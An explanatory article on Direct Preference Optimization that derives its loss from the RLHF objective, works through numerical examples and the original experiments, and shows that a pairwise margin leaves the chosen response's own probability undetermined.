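# Direct Preference Optimization: how its pairwise ranking loss works and what it neglects

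## Preference pairs, reward models and the reference policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled to show which response an annotator preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had until then used to train models on such comparisons. Developers adopted DPO quickly. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's introduction to RLHF, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

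DPO takes almost every part of its method from RLHF, including the data, the statistical assumption and the objective. But its loss (the quantity that training lowers) depends only on how the two responses in a pair compare. This is enough to teach a ranking, but it doesn't determine other things, including whether the preferred response becomes more probable.

### The language model as a policy

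A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). In pre-training, developers fit these probabilities to a very large body of unlabelled text. To generate a response, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the response ends.

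The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt, y for the response and T for the number of tokens in it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) calls a language model in this role a probabilistic policy. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire response.

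A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has probability 0.04. For long responses the product is tiny. If a response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, its probability has sixty zeros after the decimal point. Researchers therefore work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the short response is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −3.22, and that of the long one is about −139. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value nearer zero means a more probable response. Doubling a response's probability always adds 0.69 to its log-probability. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so a response can gain probability only if others lose it.

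Pre-training teaches a model to continue text. To make it better at tasks such as answering questions or writing summaries, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning next. They collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and adjust the model's parameters to maximise the log-probability of those responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out two weaknesses in this objective. It does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also raises the probability of every demonstration in the data, including poor ones. Because supervised fine-tuning only provides examples to imitate, it does not show the model which of two plausible responses is better.

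### Collecting comparisons

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In the basic recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and ask an annotator which is better. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, but they drew the summaries from several sources, including earlier and later versions of their model and the posters' own summaries. On a subset that the researchers also judged, the hired annotators agreed with them 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A different careful reader might therefore have reversed roughly one label in four.

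The annotator can be a language model instead of a person. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for methods like DPO now contain synthetic preferences, in which a strong language model chooses between other models' outputs.

One reason to ask people for comparisons rather than scores is that, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927, they discriminate between two stimuli more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. The contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds, and the researchers found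 that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning.

More recently, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *JudgmentBench*. They gave 51 practising lawyers AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks against a detailed rubric and compared the answers to other tasks two at a time. The comparisons matched the intended order in 66.9% of cases and the rubric scores in 54.2%. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. But much of the gain in accuracy may come from length. The researchers regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with its being longer.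 This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Longer legal answers may really be better, but the lawyers could also have used length as a shortcut.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among professional translators. They measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For English to German, agreement was 0.23 when annotators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.36 when they marked errors in two translations side by side, and 0.24 when they only chose the better translation. Choosing the better translation, the task closest to a preference pair, hardly improved agreement, though they estimate that it cost about a third less. For image captions, the raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating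 from Comparative Judgments* (2026) were faster and more consistent when they compared. Overall, there is stronger evidence that comparing saves time or money than that it is much more accurate.

Comparing responses can also be hard. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics as domains where even a relative judgement takes expertise. An annotator who cannot follow the code may judge by style instead. The label also doesn't record how difficult the choice was, so a pair that an annotator settled at a glance gets the same label as one they hesitated over for minutes.

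### From comparisons to a reward

To train on preference pairs, one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards:

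$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sign ≻ means "is preferred by the annotator to", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, gives odds of four to one, so annotators prefer the higher-reward response 80% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

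The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 1.386 and 0 give the first response an 80% chance of being preferred, as do rewards of 101.386 and 100, or −8.614 and −10. We therefore can't tell from comparisons between responses to a prompt whether both are very good or both are very bad. Christiano and colleagues called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and rescaled them to an average of zero.

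The Bradley–Terry model idealises human preferences, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two ways in which real preferences depart from it. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce. Different annotators also want different things, and a single reward function blends their preferences. Under the model, a wrong choice becomes almost impossible when the reward difference is large enough, but people err at some constant rate even on easy pairs. To correct for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random.

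The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model to the labels. This is a second neural network, which developers usually start from the supervised fine-tuned model, with an added final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which amounts to minimising the following loss over the dataset D, where y_w is the chosen ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one:

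$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol E stands for an average, here over the pairs in D. For a single pair, the loss behaves as follows.

| Reward of chosen minus reward of rejected | Predicted probability of the observed label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.386 | 20% | 1.609 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1.386 | 80% | 0.223 |
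| 2.197 | 90% | 0.105 |
| 4.595 | 99% | 0.010 |

The loss is high when the reward model orders a pair wrongly, and once the order is right, widening the gap between the two rewards lowers the loss by less and less. But the loss never reaches zero, so if a pair has just one label, a wider gap always lowers its loss a little further, even where a hundred annotators would have split 80 to 20. The reward model can learn about such a split only from many labels, on the same pair or on similar ones.

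### Training against the reward model

The second stage trains the policy to produce responses with high reward. Developers start from the supervised fine-tuned model and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

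The first part is the average reward of the responses the policy generates. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also averaged over prompts, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses is from the reference policy's. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

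The coefficient beta (β) sets how much reward the policy loses for moving away from the reference policy. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the penalty is beta times the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.303. The penalty therefore takes 0.23 off that response's reward when beta is 0.1, and 2.303 when beta is 1. The larger beta is, the less the policy can move from the reference policy for the same gain in reward.

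The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation fitted to a limited range of responses, and its scores for text outside that range may mean very little. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using an automatic sentiment classifier's score as the reward. The policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive on average. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. In the book experiments, the penalty also helped define the task, since annotators judged only style and the reference policy supplied coherence.

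Two-stage RLHF worked in the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, where people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. But the training was complicated. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers could not simply differentiate the average reward through the sampling step, so they used reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises or lowers their probabilities according to whether they did better or worse than predicted by another network, the value function. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, the reward model and the value function the same size, and the penalty also requires probabilities from the reference policy, so training used four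 large networks.

Sampling adds to the computation, because the policy must generate each response token by token before the reward model can score it. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses in a training run, compared with about 60,000 human labels for their summarisation models. As the policy changes, its responses also become less like those the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training to counter this, they retrained the reward model 19 times in a run. Raheja and Pochhi add that PPO is notoriously unstable and needs careful tuning.

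Rafailov and colleagues argue for DPO by citing the same two burdens, which are training several models and sampling from the policy inside the training loop. DPO removes the separate reward model and the sampling. It needs the preference pairs, the policy and the reference policy, and trains on a fixed dataset much as supervised fine-tuning does.

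## The 2023 paper: from preference pairs to a loss on the model itself

The second stage of RLHF, which trains the policy against the reward model, has an exact solution in theory. In that solution, a response's reward depends on how much more probable the response is under the best policy than under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to rewrite the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards. The derivation has four steps.

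### Step 1: the best policy for a given reward

Suppose that every possible response y to a prompt x has a known reward r(x, y). The reward term and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are both averages over the policy's responses, so they fit inside one average:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

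Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The reward term is then r/β, which equals the logarithm of exp(r/β), where exp(a) means the number e raised to the power a. It can therefore move into the denominator of the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

This would be the KL divergence between the policy and the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values for all possible responses do not generally sum to one. Dividing each value by their total fixes this. The total is called the partition function, Z(x):

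$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the rewards, beta and the reference policy, but not on the policy that training is looking for. With Z(x) in place, the quantity to minimise is a KL divergence minus log Z(x), and only the KL divergence changes with the policy. Its smallest value is zero, which the policy reaches by matching the rescaled denominator exactly:

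$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the best policy, each response's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Here is the calculation for an invented prompt with only three possible responses.

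| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Factor (beta 1) | Product (beta 1) | Best policy (beta 1) | Best policy (beta 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.263 | 0.102 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.386 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.421 | 0.653 |

When beta is 1, the products sum to 1.9, which is Z(x), and dividing each product by 1.9 gives the best policy. C has the highest reward but reaches only 42%, because it started from 20%. Halving beta squares the factors, giving 1, 4 and 16, and C rises to 65%.

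This formula is older than DPO. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived it for language models and interpreted it as an update of beliefs, in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. They also note that without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same interpretation to rewards from automatic correctness checks.

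The derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution. A real language model has a fixed architecture, and Korbak and colleagues note that such a model may be unable to represent the best policy, in which case training can only approximate it.

### Step 2: solving for the reward

The formula for the best policy is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, which is too many to add up. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum from samples takes a lot of computation.

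They therefore used the formula in the opposite direction. Instead of calculating the best policy from the reward, they took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The table confirms this. With beta 1, response C's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.421, and the logarithm of 0.421/0.20 is 0.744. Adding the logarithm of Z(x), 0.642, gives C's reward of 1.386. For response A, the logarithm of the ratio is −0.642, so the sum is 0, which is A's reward.

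The first term on the right depends only on the probabilities that two language models give to one response, which are easy to calculate. The second term still contains Z(x), but it is the same for A, B and C because Z(x) depends on the prompt, not the response.

### Step 3: cancelling the partition function

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

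$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the example, the reward of C minus the reward of A is 1.386, and 0.744 − (−0.642) is also 1.386. Someone who knew only the probabilities of A and C under the two models could work out that annotators prefer C to A 80% of the time, without knowing that B exists.

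The partition function Z(x) cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt; otherwise, two different partition functions would remain. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of several responses.

### Step 4: the loss

Up to this point, π* has been the best policy for some reward that nobody has measured. The last step puts the policy in training in its place, written π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Training then looks for the parameters that make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. Each response gets an implicit reward, and the margin of a pair is the difference between two of them:

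$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of minus the logarithm of σ(margin):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model in two-stage RLHF, except that the language model's implicit rewards replace the outputs of a separate network. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this substitution.

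Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward, which must be the logarithm of a probability ratio, can in principle fit any preferences that an explicit reward can fit, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Among reward functions that differ only by such additions, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. In the three-response example, it gives −0.642 to A, 0.051 to B and 0.744 to C, which are the original rewards minus 0.642.

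To calculate the loss for a pair, a program needs four log-probabilities: those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference policy. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that the reference policy never changes, so developers can calculate its log-probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory use by about half.

### What the reference policy and beta do in the formula

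Rearranging the margin makes the role of the reference policy easier to see:

$$m = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the gap between the two log-probabilities under the policy, and the second is the same gap under the reference policy. The second gap is constant for each pair and serves as the baseline for measuring progress. A positive margin means the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

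DPO can predict a preference for the chosen response even when the policy is more likely to generate the rejected one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example in which beta is 1. The rejected response's log-probability is 3 higher than the chosen response's under the reference policy, but only 1 higher under the current policy. The margin is therefore 2, and the predicted preference for the chosen response is 88%.

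Training usually starts with the policy identical to the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, both implicit rewards are 0 and the margin is 0. The loss is therefore ln 2, or about 0.693, for every pair, regardless of how good the responses are or how clear the annotator's choice was. When no supervised fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses alone. The loss still starts at 0.693, but the model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses.

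Beta multiplies the whole margin, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference policy, because the same predicted preference requires a larger change in the probabilities. To predict an 80% preference, the product must reach 1.386. With beta 1, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must become 4 times what it was under the reference policy. With beta 0.5 it must become 16 times as large, and with beta 0.1 about a million times. In a long response, even a millionfold change can be small per token. If the whole change came from a chosen response of 200 tokens, each token's probability would need to rise by only about 7% on average.

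Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared values of beta on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that lowering it generally improved performance on an instruction-following benchmark, up to a point. Beta is the only control DPO has on how far the policy moves from the reference model. PPO measures this distance on freshly sampled responses and can adjust the penalty during training, while DPO, as Lambert points out, optimises towards a solution set by the dataset and the chosen beta.

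### The gradient

Each training step calculates the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. For a single pair, the gradient calculation has two parts.

The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of the loss −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m).

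The second is how the margin changes with the two log-probabilities. It rises by beta for every unit that the chosen response's log-probability rises, and falls by beta for every unit that the rejected response's log-probability rises. Multiplying the two parts gives:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

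These are equal and opposite. A training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same strength. In terms of the model's parameters, the gradient for the pair is:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The reference policy does not appear inside the square brackets because its log-probabilities do not change with θ. It affects training only through the margin m in the weight σ(−m).

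Equal pushes on the two responses' probabilities do not guarantee equal movements, because the same parameters determine both. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for a function that returns the largest number in a list. In the paper's simplified model, if the chosen response takes the maximum and the rejected one takes the minimum, the update strengthens the choice of the maximum. If the rejected response also takes the maximum but wrongly replaces negative results with zero, the two pushes cancel on what the responses have in common, and the update only discourages the replacement by zero.

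The weight concentrates training on pairs that the policy has not yet learned. The table shows this for one example pair as its margin grows. Under the reference policy, the chosen response has a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response has −115, and beta is 0.1.

| Margin | Chosen minus rejected log-probability under the policy | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | σ(−margin) | Push on each log-probability |
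|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 1.386 | 8.86 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 35 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

At the start, every pair has a weight of one half, so the first update treats all pairs alike. The weight falls to two fifths of its initial value at a margin of 1.386 and to about a twenty-eighth at a margin of 4, but like the loss, it never reaches zero. The second column gives only the gap between the two log-probabilities, because a margin does not determine the value of either one.

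A pair with a negative margin has a weight above one half. The weight is 0.8 at a margin of −1.386 and approaches 1 as the margin becomes more negative. This is useful when the label is right and the policy hasn't learned it. But if the annotator made a mistake and the rest of the data trains the policy toward the opposite preference, the mislabelled pair also gets a large weight.

### Removing the weight

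A simpler method would raise the log-probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones without weighting the pairs. This is close to an older technique called unlikelihood training, which Rafailov and colleagues included as a baseline. When they tried it on summaries of Reddit posts, one output began with "girl" and then repeated "when" until it ended. Another began with a few words about an old woman tripping, then also repeated "when" to the end. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless.

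"Direct Preference Optimization" attributes the failure to lowering the likelihood of rejected responses without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that pushes it down with constant strength can keep improving its objective long after the model has learned to avoid those responses. In DPO, the push weakens as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows.

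The paper shows two such samples and does not report how often the breakdown happened. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the weight from that of the reference policy, because the reference policy enters the gradient only through the weight, so removing one removes both. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DPO needs something to limit its updates, but it does not establish that this weight is the best choice.

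### The experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Developers have used it on newer models, including Olmo 3 in November 2025. However, Lambert now considers it a way to get a good model rather than the best one.

In the most controlled experiment, models had to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone from openings of two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers knew what every method should be maximising. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs among the four, which gave 150,000 preference pairs.

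A method can gain reward by moving further from the reference policy, so the researchers compared the reward that each method reached at a given KL divergence. They made 22 training runs with different settings, including beta values from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target KL divergences from 3 to 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence on test prompts. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model from the pairs.

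This last comparison is the most informative because that version of PPO had a perfect reward and aimed at the same objective, so its lower results must come from the optimisation, not from errors in a reward model. However, the experiment was unusually clean because the classifier always chose the continuation it scored as more positive, so the labels had none of the noise or disagreement of human annotators.

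For summarisation, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts and human comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to judge each method's summaries against human-written reference summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model, so the gain came from the comparison with rejected summaries.

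The researchers then checked GPT-4's judgements against people's. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly current or recent Stanford students in technical subjects, compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO at its best temperature. They preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. If the judgements were independent, chance could move this figure by about six percentage points either way. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because most of the comparisons had two judges each.

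GPT-4's judgement of the same comparison depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked which summary was both precise and concise, but only 47% when asked simply which better covered the important points. The researchers found that with the simpler prompt GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the other prompt for their main results. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual volunteers 67% of the time, about as often as the volunteers agreed with each other (65%). DPO's lead over PPO in summarisation is therefore plausible but modest, and a different prompt could have reversed it.

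For dialogue, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected response. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the chosen responses in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those chosen responses. It also matched or beat a compute-intensive method that samples 128 responses for each prompt and returns the one a reward model scores highest.

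This experiment includes no working PPO model. The researchers tried one released by other developers, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a rough substitute for PPO. GPT-4 also made mistakes as a judge. When asked what 7 plus 2 is, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen response was "11", which GPT-4 preferred as direct and accurate even though it is wrong. The researchers also saw the DPO model's win rate decline slightly later in training and wondered whether the model had begun to over-optimise its implicit reward.

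Finally, Rafailov and colleagues tested the policies trained on Reddit posts by having them summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, a kind of text that neither method had trained on. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 31% and 23%. PPO had the advantage of also training on Reddit posts without preference labels, which DPO can't use. Both methods lost to the reference summaries most of the time, and they describe the result only as initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO.

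## One pair, many policies with the same loss

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the margin, and many policies give the same pair the same margin. Some of these policies make the chosen response more probable than the reference policy does, while others make it much less probable. An invented example shows how much two such policies can differ and what information is needed to choose between them.

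### Two policies with a loss of 0.223

Suppose beta is 1 and the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.20 to the chosen response, 0.20 to the rejected response, and 0.60 to all other responses combined. Training could produce either of the following two policies.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Implicit reward of chosen | Implicit reward of rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
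| Reference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 1.386 | 0.223 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | −1.609 | −2.996 | 1.386 | 0.223 |

Both policies make the chosen response four times as probable as the rejected one, so both predict that annotators will prefer it 80% of the time. Policy A doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's. Policy B cuts the chosen response to a fifth of its original probability and the rejected response to a twentieth, and 95% of its output is text that no annotator compared. The loss gradient with respect to the two log-probabilities is also the same under A and B, because its weight depends on the margin, which is the same for both. At this loss, the chosen response can have any probability up to 0.80, as long as the rejected response is a quarter as probable.

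Asking more annotators about the same pair would not distinguish the two policies. If 80 out of 100 preferred the chosen response, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 1.386, which both policies have.

Which policy is right depends on how good the other responses are. Suppose the true rewards are 1.386 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, which fits the 80% preference. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. Before rescaling, this gives 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 for the chosen response and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 for the rejected one.

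- If everything else has a reward of 0.51, its product is 0.60 × 1.667 = 1. The total is 2, and dividing by 2 gives policy A.
- If everything else has a reward of 3.46, its product is 0.60 × 31.67 = 19. The total is 20, and dividing by 20 gives policy B.

In the second case, both responses in the pair are poor compared with the model's other possible responses, so the best policy gives them little probability. The boundary between the two cases is a reward of 1.609 for all other responses, where the chosen response should keep its original probability of 20%. An annotator who saw only the two responses would label the pair the same way in all these cases.

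A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore not an error in itself. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) built an artificial problem in which such a fall is correct. They described 100 possible responses by 16 numerical features, made the reward a weighted sum of those features, and generated 10,000 preference pairs from only 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and a reinforcement learning method both lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best response. This worked because what the methods learned about the features from the pairs also applied to the unseen response.

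The researchers then removed the shared features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about another. They used 500 responses, and their pairs covered half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, although it had no information about which of those were good. DPO can therefore move towards policy B whether or not B is right.

### Which missing levels matter

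It is easy to confuse this problem with a harmless property of the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels just as the partition function did. They also have the same best policy, because f(x) multiplies every term in its formula by the same factor, which rescaling removes:

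$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+f(x)}{\beta}\right)=\exp\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\beta}\right)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, rewards of 1.386, 0 and 0.51 lead to policy A, and adding 10 to each leads to the same policy. The function f(x) sets the level of rewards for one prompt compared with another. This level doesn't affect the best policy, because a policy only divides probability among responses to the same prompt. Implicit rewards omit this level, so comparing them across prompts as quality scores would be misleading.

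Policies A and B differ in the pair's rewards relative to those of the other responses to the same prompt. Raising the reward of every other response from 0.51 to 3.46 while leaving the pair's rewards unchanged does not shift all the rewards equally, so the two sets of rewards are not equivalent and their best policies differ. If annotators compared the chosen response with one of the others, they would prefer the chosen response 71% of the time when the other's reward is 0.51 and 11% of the time when it is 3.46. Such comparisons would reveal the difference, but a single pair doesn't include them.

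The margin is supposed to represent how much better one response is than the other. Many labels would reveal the size of this gap, but a single label shows only which response was preferred.

### Does two-stage RLHF have the same problem?

The best defence of DPO is that the labels contain no information about the level, so a reward model trained on the same pairs doesn't learn it either. The reward model minimises the same loss, and it could give every other response a reward of 0.51 or 3.46 without changing its loss on the pair.

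As a claim about the data, this is correct. But two-stage RLHF has a second stage, in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generated. The RLHF objective, which is average reward minus the KL penalty, therefore does distinguish A from B:

| Policy | DPO loss | RLHF objective if everything else scores 0.51 | RLHF objective if everything else scores 3.46 |
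|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.223 | 0.69 | 2.17 |
| B | 0.223 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

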